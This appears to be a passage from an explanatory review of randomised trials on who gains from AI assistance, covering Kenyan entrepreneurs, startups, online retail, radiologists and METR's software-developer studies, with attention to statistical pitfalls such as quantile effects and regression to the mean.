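Otis and colleagues also planned the split in advance. They balanced the two groups on starting performance when they assigned the adviser, and they describe the comparison as preregistered. According to the timeline in the published version's online appendix, they registered their plan on 21 August 2023, after the three earlier surveys. The typical owner answered the first survey on results with the adviser on 5 September.

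The researchers split the Kenyan firms by starting performance because earlier studies had found that AI helps less productive workers most. An aid agency that relied on those studies to give the AI adviser to the weakest firms first would have chosen the group that lost from it. Starting performance did predict who would gain in Kenya, but in the opposite direction from the support and writing trials, and nobody could have known this from the earlier results.

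The appendix reports three comparisons of this kind:

| Characteristic known beforehand | Chance of a difference this large if the effects were equal | After correcting for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting performance | 1% | 3% |
| Gender | 24% | 36% |
| Using ChatGPT at least once a week | 52% | 52% |

Only the result for starting performance is significant at the usual 5% level. Women and men may still have gained differently, since 640 firms are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The result for earlier ChatGPT use is even harder to interpret. In the appendix, 36% of owners used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, including 38% of the comparison group. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contradicts this by reporting that 80% of owners had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool. If the appendix is correct,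 many owners in the comparison group already had an AI to ask for advice, and the trial measured what a specially prepared adviser added to it.

The estimates changed between the 2024 working paper and the published version:

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the effects on strong and weak firms | 0.27 standard deviations | over 0.20 |
| Weak firms | about 8% worse | nearly 10% worse |
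| Strong firms | just over 15% better | "may have benefited" by over 15% |

The gap shrank and the claim about strong firms became more cautious. In the appendix, the loss among weak firms is significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple tests, but the gain among strong firms is not. The common summary that AI helped the best firms and hurt the rest therefore has stronger evidence for the harm than for the benefit. The size of the gap remains uncertain because each subgroup has only about 160 firms.

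The owners reported these figures themselves, perhaps inaccurately. Owners who wanted to please the researchers would probably have exaggerated their success with the adviser, which could produce a false gain among strong firms but not a false loss among weak ones.

### Which advice the owners followed

Weak and strong owners used the adviser about equally and asked about similar topics, such as finding customers, managing money and raising livestock. Among those who used it, the median weak owner sent 9 messages and the median strong owner 8, and both received a median of 15 suggestions. Otis and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in what owners did with the advice, using the owners' own descriptions of how they had changed their businesses.

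Owners were more likely to use a word in their descriptions if the adviser had used it with them, even after allowing for the words in their own questions. This suggests that owners acted on the advice, and the link was somewhat stronger for strong firms. Strong owners with the adviser also used more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than strong owners without it. Otis and colleagues take this as a sign that these owners made changes specific to their businesses. One car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories.

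Weak owners who had the adviser were more likely to mention discounts or advertising. Otis and colleagues argue that these generic steps cut revenue or raised costs without attracting enough new customers. Poor checking of AI advice, as in the model of Huang and colleagues, would have the same result.

However, the figures on discounts and advertising don't fit this explanation perfectly. Among owners without the adviser, 41% of the weak and 55% of the strong mentioned one or the other, so both were common among successful firms too. The adviser raised the weak owners' share by about 12 percentage points, to roughly the level of strong owners without it. Discounts and advertising may hurt only when they don't suit the business, as the researchers suggest, but a word search can't show whether they did. One strong owner with the adviser described giving discounts to customers who bought in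 bulk, which is very different from cutting every price.

Access to the adviser made strong owners about 10 percentage points more likely to mention it when describing their changes. The increase among weak owners was 2 points and not statistically significant. Weak owners may have followed its advice less, or followed it without mentioning it.

The researchers also planned to test seven other explanations with survey questions, including better time management and easier access to information. None of the average effects on these measures was significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence that weak owners chose badly therefore comes from the text analysis, which the working paper calls exploratory. A trial could test this directly by giving some weak owners only suggestions that an experienced local adviser had approved. If bad choices caused the loss, it should disappear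 in that group.

### Startups that learned where to use AI

Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers in Kenya, later worked with Hyunjin Kim and Dahyeon Kim on a trial with firms that already had AI. Their paper, *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), covers 515 startups from around the world in an online training programme that the business school INSEAD ran from September 2025. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* reports that every startup got about $25,000 worth of AI credits and partner tools, along with weekly three-hour technical lessons.

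The groups differed only in their weekly workshops, where the comparison group studied ordinary methods for building a business and the treated group studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI. One startup, for example, had used people to copy payment records between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites, then switched to a single automated process that left only the exceptions to staff. Founders in both groups already had AI, so the trial measures what they gain from learning where to use it, not the gain from having AI at all.

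According to Nielsen, treated startups found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the 6.1 found by the other group. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for labour did not change.

These are large effects for a change in a weekly workshop, and there are two reasons to be cautious about the revenue figure. The trial's registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists the number of AI uses, an index of business milestones and survival after six months as the main outcomes, and revenue as a secondary one. The treated founders also knew that the programme wanted them to find uses for AI, which may have encouraged them to report more.

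The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above. In *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau reports 255 treated startups and 260 others, so only about 26 firms in each group are above the 90th percentile and 13 above the 95th. A few exceptional firms could therefore strongly influence the result.

### Gains at the top of the distribution

A gain at the 90th percentile does not show which firms gained, so the best startups did not necessarily gain most. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, nevertheless interprets the result as a sign that AI raises what top ventures can achieve.

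To estimate an effect at the 90th percentile, researchers find the revenue that 90% of the treated firms fall below at the end of the experiment, do the same for the comparison group, and subtract. This difference, called a quantile effect, compares firms at the same rank in each group. Those firms may have started with very different revenues.

Suppose four comparison firms end with revenues of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and four treated firms end with 1, 2, 3 and 20. The quantile effect is zero at the three lower positions and 10 at the top. If the groups were exactly alike beforehand, the treated firms would also have earned 1, 2, 3 and 10 without the treatment. Here are two of the ways in which they could have reached 1, 2, 3 and 20:

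| Treated firm | Revenue without treatment | With treatment, if the leader doubles | With treatment, if the weakest leaps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Average gain | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If D, the leader, doubles its revenue from 10 to 20, no firm loses. If A, the weakest firm, goes from 1 to 20 instead, D falls from 10 to 1. The final revenues, the average gain and the quantile effects are the same in both cases. An investor with a stake in all four firms would do equally well in either, but treating only leaders like D would produce a gain of 10 in the first case and a loss of 9 in the second.

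A quantile effect equals the gain of the firms at that quantile only if the treatment doesn't change how the firms rank. That is a strong assumption for startups. The institute at Harvard describes one in the trial that went from zero to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme. A firm like that could move from the bottom of the distribution to near the top.

The lower part of the distribution is also hard to interpret because many startups had no revenue. Buteau reports that about a third had revenue at the start. *The Mapping Problem*, a blogger's partly AI-drafted notes on the paper, cites a chart in which 48.1% of the comparison group and 46.6% of the treated group had revenue. If that chart describes the end of the programme, the median firm in both groups earned nothing. The effect at the median would then be zero even if the workshops had led some firms to make their first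 sales and caused others to miss out on theirs, so it would not show that ordinary startups were unaffected.

### Where the gaining startups began

To learn whether the leading startups gained most, researchers need to group firms by their position before the trial and compare treated and untreated firms within each group. In the example, comparing firms that started like D would show a gain of 10 in one case and a loss of 9 in the other. Otis and colleagues used this method in Kenya.

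The startup researchers did compare firms by their starting position. Nielsen reports that the gains were not strongly concentrated among startups that were ahead at the start, and *The Mapping Problem* reports no larger gains for firms with more traction (early signs of success). Founders' technical background did not predict the gain either. The largest gains were at the top of the final distribution, but there is no sign that they went mainly to the firms that began there.

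The workshops' effect on gaining paying customers was 19.6 percentage points larger among startups that did not yet have any, according to a passage quoted in *The Mapping Problem*. Much of that difference is unavoidable, because a firm that already has customers cannot gain its first one. Buteau reports that 55.3% of the startups had customers at the start, which left them little or no room to improve on this measure.

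The finding that leaders gained no more than others may also depend on how the researchers measured traction. When they assigned the workshops, they scored each startup from 0 to 3, with one point each for having revenue, having raised investment and having launched a product. A startup earning $100 a month gets the same revenue point as one earning $100,000. If the researchers also used this score to compare gains, they could have missed a large gain among the few firms that already earned most. Grouping firms by their revenue before the workshops would be a better test, though with so few high earners the estimates would be imprecise. The public part of the registered plan lists no comparison of gains by starting position, so this result is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.

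The two trials tested different help for different firms, so their results do not contradict each other. The startups had already won places in a competitive programme, so few of them may have been as weak as the lower half of the Kenyan firms. The Kenyan owners had to sort through the adviser's suggestions themselves, whereas the startup founders studied examples that the organisers had already chosen. The startup trial also used AI models that were about two years newer.

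### Online shoppers and sellers

A firm can also use AI on its customers' behalf, so that neither customers nor staff have to learn a new tool. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, tested this at a large online retail platform that connects small sellers with buyers in over 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including search, product descriptions and customer service. For each one, the researchers randomly chose which customers or products would get the AI version.

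Effects on sales ranged from undetectable to 16.3%. The largest came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, compared with no customer service. Gains were smaller, about 2% to 3%, when AI refined searches or wrote product descriptions, because the platform already had other ways of doing both. AI had no detectable effect in advertising. As in the trials with workers, the gain depended on what people would have had without the AI.

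Less experienced customers responded most. They probably had more trouble finding and judging products, so AI could help them more. A retailer knows beforehand how experienced customers are on its platform, so it could use this to predict who will respond. Sales rose because more visitors bought something, while the average order value stayed the same. Customers did not return more products or leave worse ratings.

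Smaller and newer sellers also seemed to gain more than larger ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. If the pattern is real, it is the reverse of the Kenyan one, perhaps because the platform decided how to use the AI. A small seller could benefit from a better product description without having to judge the quality of an AI's business advice.

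## Measuring the same person with and without AI

Most trials so far could estimate gains only for groups, such as new support agents or weak firms, not for individuals. When work consists of many short tasks, researchers can get closer to individual gains by randomly choosing which of a person's tasks are done with AI. The person's estimated gain is the difference between their average results with and without AI.

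Each person's measured gain is still only an estimate. Someone who happens to get harder tasks in the half without AI will seem to gain more than they really do. The fewer tasks each person does, the more the estimates vary by luck, and the largest estimates are the most likely to be too high.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Yu and colleagues used this design in a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which 140 radiologists looked at chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a rib fracture, the radiologists gave the probability that the patient had it. For some of the X-rays, they also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an AI that classifies images but doesn't explain its answers. The researchers used the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. A radiologist's error was the difference between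 their probability and that average, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the specialists averaged 95 and the radiologist said 80, the error was 15 points. The gain from AI was how much a radiologist's average error fell when they saw CheXpert's probabilities.

Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 different ones without it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases in four sessions two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without AI.

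To allow for luck, Yu and colleagues used a method called empirical Bayes, which moves each radiologist's estimated gain towards the overall average, and moves it further when that radiologist's results are noisier. For example, if the variance from luck is three times the variance in true gains, an estimate 2 points above the average shrinks to 0.5 above it. After the adjustment, gains still ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points. The radiologists' errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so a gain or loss of 1 point could change how they compared with colleagues. The average gain was close to zero because AI helped about as many radiologists as it hurt.

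Yu and colleagues then asked how well a perfect predictor could do. They took the 136 radiologists who had completed a background survey and split them at the median of their estimated gains. The upper half gained 0.472 points on average, and the lower half lost 0.357. No other way of dividing these radiologists in half would give a wider gap in the estimates than this 0.83 points. A real predictor will fall short of it, because nobody knows the gains beforehand and the predictor has to use facts that are only partly related to them. The gap also doesn't prove that gains differ between people, since this split would produce a gap even if the estimates differed only by luck. Better evidence is that a wide range of gains remained after the adjustment for luck.

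In the survey, the radiologists reported their years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. Yu and colleagues fitted a model to these answers for half of the radiologists, used it to predict the gains of the other half, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.070 points, and the others improved by 0.091. None of the three factors predicted the overall gain by itself either. However, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is roughly ±0.45 if their errors are unrelated, so the data don't rule out a predictor that achieves half of the maximum gap.

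Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. Those who made larger errors alone did not clearly gain more, and the better radiologists were still better when everyone had AI.

The AI's error did predict how much radiologists gained. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' answer, radiologists who saw it reduced their error by 0.68 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. This suggests that they often couldn't tell a bad prediction from a good one. But the AI's error depends on the case rather than the radiologist, and nobody can calculate it for a new patient without already knowing the answer. A hospital could measure the AI's usual accuracy for each finding, but this is also an imperfect predictor. For two findings, bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with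 fluid), radiologists gained more when the AI was less accurate.

### Regression to the mean

Luck can make weaker workers appear to gain more from AI even when everyone gains the same amount. Suppose everyone's true score is 50 without AI and 55 with it, and luck affects only the first test, taken without AI. Half of them are unlucky and score 40, while the others are lucky and score 60. With AI, they all score 55, so the unlucky half appear to gain 15 points and the lucky half appear to lose 5.

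| | "Weak" (unlucky) | "Strong" (lucky) |
|---|---|---|
| First score without AI | 40 | 60 |
| Score with AI | 55 | 55 |
| **Apparent gain** | **15** | **−5** |
| Second score without AI, on new cases | 50 | 50 |
| **Gain measured from the second score** | **5** | **5** |

A researcher who used the same test score to decide who is weak and to calculate the gain from AI would mistakenly conclude that AI helps weak people a lot and makes strong people worse. Split sampling avoids this mistake by measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain on another.

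Yu and colleagues work out how large the false pattern is when researchers draw a line relating each person's gain to their error without AI. The slope of the line is

(C + N) ÷ (V + N),

where V is how much people's true errors vary, N is the variance that luck adds, and C is the covariance between true error and true gain. If skill has nothing to do with the gain, C is zero, but the slope is still N ÷ (V + N), which is above zero. In the example everyone has the same true skill, so V is zero too and the slope is 1, which means that each extra point of bad luck looks like an extra point of gain. Split sampling removes N from the top of the formula. The N at the bottom remains and makes any real relationship look weaker than it is, so Yu and colleagues corrected for that separately.

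They also measured skill and gain on the same cases, without split sampling. Radiologists whose error without AI was one point higher then seemed to gain 0.357 points more from using it, a highly significant result. With separate cases, the estimated extra gain was still positive but small enough to be due to chance.

A comparison group also solves the problem if researchers compare people with and without AI separately within the "weak" and "strong" groups. In the example, they would give AI to a random half of each group, then test everyone again. Without AI, the weak people would rise from 40 to 50 and the strong people would fall from 60 to 50. With AI, both would score 55, so the difference is 5 in each group. The Kenyan researchers compared firms in this way.

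A comparison group doesn't make the sorting more accurate, so the "weak" group will still include some strong people who had a bad day, and the "strong" group will include some weak people who had a good one. If weak people do gain more from AI, this mixing makes the difference look smaller than it is.

### Later radiology studies

The finding about skill may partly reflect a lack of data. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists in the public version of the same data. He measured accuracy as how often each radiologist agreed with the specialists about whether a finding was more likely present than absent. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Using split sampling, he found that radiologists whose accuracy without AI was one standard deviation lower gained 0.34 percentage points more, which just missed significance (p = 0.052).

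The pattern became stronger when Martin also accounted for calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more than equally well-calibrated peers, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate peers. Both differences were significant, and both are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points.

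However, this is a reanalysis of the same experiment. Martin did not register the analysis beforehand, and he is a co-author of the earlier study that first reported the pattern. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, meant to resemble the sample in the 2024 study, neither skill nor calibration was a significant predictor. Data from new radiologists could show whether the pattern is real.

Other radiology studies compare readers by seniority, which luck can't change, but they have few readers at each level. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, compared how many cancers radiologists found with and without AI:

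| | Found without AI | Found with AI | Gain in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4.7 | 1.9 to 7.1 |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.7 | 4.5 to 13 |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 2.0 | −1.9 to 6.4 |

Residents did not necessarily gain more than consultants, even though the residents' gains were statistically significant and the consultants' gain was not. The margins of error for junior residents and consultants overlap from 1.9 to 6.4 points, so those two groups may have gained the same amount.

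Reviews of several studies can also have little data at some levels of experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several papers in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of studies on lung nodules, AI raised the share of nodules found by 17.4 percentage points for juniors and 11 points for seniors. The figure for seniors comes from a single study, and the studies defined "junior" differently, so the review warns against concluding that juniors gain more.

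Radiologists also differ in how much they follow the AI, which could make their gains unequal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, which 389 radiologists read over twelve years. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot, but only 84% where it found one. Some overruled it much more often than others, and these differences persisted. The study has not yet estimated how the AI affected their accuracy, so it doesn't show whether those who followed it more often were right to.

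### Developers' forecasts of their own gains

Even if experience and skill are poor predictors, people might know how much AI will help them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial from early 2025 that tested this. The 16 developers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed tasks they wanted to do anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

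Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F,

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including F allows for the fact that some tasks are harder than others. The change in time is e^β − 1, which gives the 19% slowdown. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

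The developers were wrong about the average effect, but their forecasts helped show where AI would slow them down least. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. The less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them. They made the forecasts before anyone knew which tasks would have AI, so the forecasts could be used to predict its effect in advance. An employer could ask staff which tasks they expect AI to help with most and ignore their estimates of the hours saved.

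The evidence for this is limited. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to compare groups of tasks reliably. The forecasts also vary by both task and person. An employer deciding who gets a licence needs to know whether people who expect large gains do better than colleagues who expect small ones, which is hard to learn from 16 people.

An estimate for each developer is even less certain, because each did only about 15 tasks. By these estimates, AI slowed three-quarters of the developers, but the data are too limited to reliably identify the few who gained. Such results are also fragile. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice matters. After the paper came out, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had actually used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial.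 AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the experienced group reduced its gain to about zero.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, including agents that write and test code by themselves. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (margin of error: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new developers (a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

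Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust these numbers. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

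Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Two hypothetical developers, Ines and Tom, each have ten equally long tasks. AI would save Ines 50% of the time on four of her tasks and 5% on the other six. It would save Tom 15% on each of his.

| | Ines | Tom | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved on all their tasks | 23% | 15% | 19% |
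| Time saved on the tasks they submit, if Ines holds back her best four | 5% | 15% | 11% |

The trial would understate the average gain and rank the two developers in the wrong order. If Ines refused to take part, it would miss her gain entirely. When a study loses the people and tasks with the largest gains, the gains it finds will be too small and too similar, and a predictor that would have identified Ines will seem not to work.

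Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish are easier on average, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

METR (2026) concludes that its figures probably understate the gain. That is true only if the people and tasks missing from the trial would actually have gained more, not only if developers expected them to. Forecasts in the first trial partly support this, since the tasks with the highest expected savings did go better. But people can also prefer AI for reasons other than speed. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed most of them down, and some said that working with it took less effort. A developer who refuses to work without AI may value the lower effort more than the speed.

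The first trial probably lost some tasks in this way too. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes how a participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to fit into the study, though AI might have saved more time on them.

METR is considering several changes to the design. It could pay more for shorter trials, or set fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back. It could also have each developer do all of their tasks with AI or all of them without it. This last change would reduce the bias from held-back tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the study could no longer estimate each person's gain.

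### Forecasts in the second trial

The blogger TFD (2026) tested the developers' forecasts again in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, using the data METR released from the second trial. TFD found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 6% on average over all tasks.

This agrees with the first trial, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after seeing the data. The blogger first tried the plain difference between the two forecasts, got odd results, and then tried several cut-offs to find one that produced a large gap. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the best one will usually produce some gap, even if the forecasts are useless. TFD also gives no margins of error.

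Another weakness of the cut-off is that it favours long tasks. A developer who expects AI to cut a task from 5 hours to 4 passes, while one who expects to cut a task from 50 minutes to 10 does not, despite expecting to save a much larger share of the time. A fairer test would use the first trial's cut-off of one third, which METR set before the second trial began.

TFD also estimated a gain for each developer, and the highest was 25%. In a rough calculation of the bias from refusals, the blogger assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and would have had gains near the top of the range. This raised the overall estimate to 20%. There are no data on the missing half, so the calculation shows only how large the bias could be.

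### Newer evidence on individual gains

METR has looked for ways to measure gains without asking anyone to work without AI. Amy Deng's analysis for METR (2026), published in February, covered 5,305 records of sessions that seven METR technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model read the records and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. Deng divided that estimate by the time each person spent. By this measure, AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast.

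The person with the largest gain ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. How people organise their work with AI may affect their gain, and a trial in which people do one task at a time would miss this. But seven people are too few to establish the effect, and the estimated gains are probably too high. The AI model's time estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's own, and most were longer. Some of the work was also not worth doing without AI, so the time it would have taken by hand overstates its value. Deng treats the results as a rough upper limit.

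People's own reports are no more reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven respondents reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. An employer that gave licences to the people who claim the largest gains might therefore reward overconfidence.

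For METR's newest study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the test results. The slowdown that METR measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects researchers now, but a figure for the whole company doesn't show which researchers gained most.

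## Tests of personal traits as predictors

Experience and unaided skill were poor predictors of which of the radiologists gained from AI. Better predictors might include knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable, working well with a chatbot, and habitually checking its answers. Researchers have tested all three, but sometimes only after people had started using the AI. A trait inferred from what people type to a chatbot describes how they used the tool, so it can't help an employer decide who should get it.

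### Knowing how often one is right

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people in the United States to judge from photographs of 160 faces the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half 23 to 26. A random 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the faces. The AI was an image classifier trained to guess ages, not a chatbot. The researchers told participants that it did better than the average person but worse than the best.

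The researchers measured two traits on the faces that people judged without AI. Ability was the share of faces that a person put on the correct side of 50%. Calibration compared that share with the person's confidence. Someone who answers 80% or 20% is 80% confident of being right. If they are 80% confident on average but right only 65% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 points. The calibration score is

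C = −|average confidence − share of answers that are right|,

so a perfectly calibrated person scores zero, and overconfidence and underconfidence count equally. Nearly 80% of participants were overconfident.

AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with lower ability gained more, and among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more. The researchers' estimates imply these gains for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each trait:

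| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Calibration matters because people have to decide when to trust the AI over themselves. Overconfident participants lost out most on faces that the AI got right, and underconfident ones on faces that it got wrong. Since most people were overconfident, those who were better calibrated at the same ability were mostly less confident. Even so, 68% of participants with AI did worse than they would have by copying its estimates.

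Once the researchers controlled for ability, calibration did not predict accuracy in the group that never had AI, so it is not just a second measure of ability. They also used split sampling, measuring the traits and the gains on different faces.

However, they did not take all of these measurements beforehand. Participants judged the faces in eight blocks of 20, and the AI's estimates appeared in the second, third, fifth and eighth. Three of the four unaided blocks therefore came after people had seen the AI's estimates, which may have changed their confidence or how they judged faces. A large change is less likely because nobody learned the right answers during the experiment. Putting all the unaided blocks first would avoid this problem, although people might then be more tired when they got the AI.

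Caplin and colleagues also calculated how much AI would reduce inequality if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They used their estimates to predict each person's accuracy, and measured inequality as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI | Reduction from 5.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points | 34% |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points | 61% |

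Perfect calibration would hardly change the gap without AI, but with AI it would shrink the gap much further, because low-ability people, who could gain most, also tend to be among the worst calibrated. These figures come from a calculation that assumes people who learned to judge themselves accurately would gain as much as people who already do. Nobody in the experiment became better calibrated. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in under an hour, but leave open whether it would help people work with AI.

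Martin's reanalysis of the radiology data is the only check on a different task. It showed the same pattern, though it was not significant in the smaller subsample.

### One score for working alone, another for working with AI

Doing well with AI could be a separate ability. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this with data from *ChatBench*, a Microsoft project in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Everyone first answered three questions alone, and some answered three more alone. They all then answered other questions with a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random.

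On average, people got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o raised that by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. (On their project page for the 2025 version, Riedl and Weidmann gave larger gains of 29 and 23 points.)

To separate the two abilities, they used an item-response model, a method that exam designers use to score people who have answered different questions. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so nobody loses credit for getting harder questions. The chance of a correct answer is

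- alone: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))
- with AI: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here θ is a person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability with AI, β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have AI. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one point above the difficulty has a 73% chance. Suppose two people both have κ = 1.5, but one has θ = 0 and the other θ = 1. On a question with β = 1 and γ = 0, AI raises the first person's chance from 27% to 62% and the second's from 50% to 62%.

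Riedl and Weidmann then fitted a simpler model with one ability per person and compared how well it and the two-ability model predicted answers they had held back. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the answers people chose. The two-ability model scored 50.9 points higher, about five times the margin that chance would typically produce. It also predicted better among people who had answered six questions alone. Doing well with AI therefore depends on more than unaided ability.

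It is less clear how separate ability with AI is from unaided ability. Their correlation was 0.34, so unaided ability explained only about 12% of the variation in ability with AI. Among people with six unaided answers, the correlation was 0.64, so unaided ability explained about 41%, or as much as 62% within the margin of error. The second estimate deserves more weight because three questions measure a person's ability poorly. The researchers make no claims about individual participants for the same reason.

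Lower unaided ability predicted a larger gain from AI, and the variance in ability fell from 1.39 without AI to 0.58 with it. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the limited room for improvement on multiple-choice questions explains part of this. Regression to the mean may also explain some of it, because unaided answers are used to estimate both ability and gain. The statistical model reduces this problem by pulling uncertain scores towards the average.

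A person's ability with AI can't be an advance predictor, because it is measured from answers they gave with AI. An employer could perhaps measure it in a short tryout. People who did well with AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to do well on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. That suggests a tryout on some tasks would give some indication of performance on others.

A tryout with one AI may be a weaker predictor of how much someone would gain from a different AI. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people classified reviews or answered logic questions. Most of them saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it questions. On two of the three tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgement was. Someone who defers readily gains from an accurate AI and loses from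 a poor one. On all 23 items that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone.

### Reasoning about what the AI knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. People who have more of it tend to make better teammates, so Riedl and Weidmann tested whether it also helps people work with AI. They had GPT-4.1 rate each person's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability. In Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, Riedl describes participants who asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without saying what the question was. Others said they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

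The ratings are a rough measure. Riedl and Weidmann paid 32 people to rate 120 of the conversations, and individual raters hardly agreed with one another. Their average ratings agreed moderately well with GPT-4.1's.

People with higher ratings for theory of mind did better with AI but not clearly better alone. The link is weak, however. The ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that is unrelated to their unaided ability, so they explain about 5% of its variation. The estimated effect of theory of mind was more than two and a half times as large with AI as without it. But this difference is imprecisely estimated, and its margin of error includes zero under some of the statistical assumptions the researchers tried.

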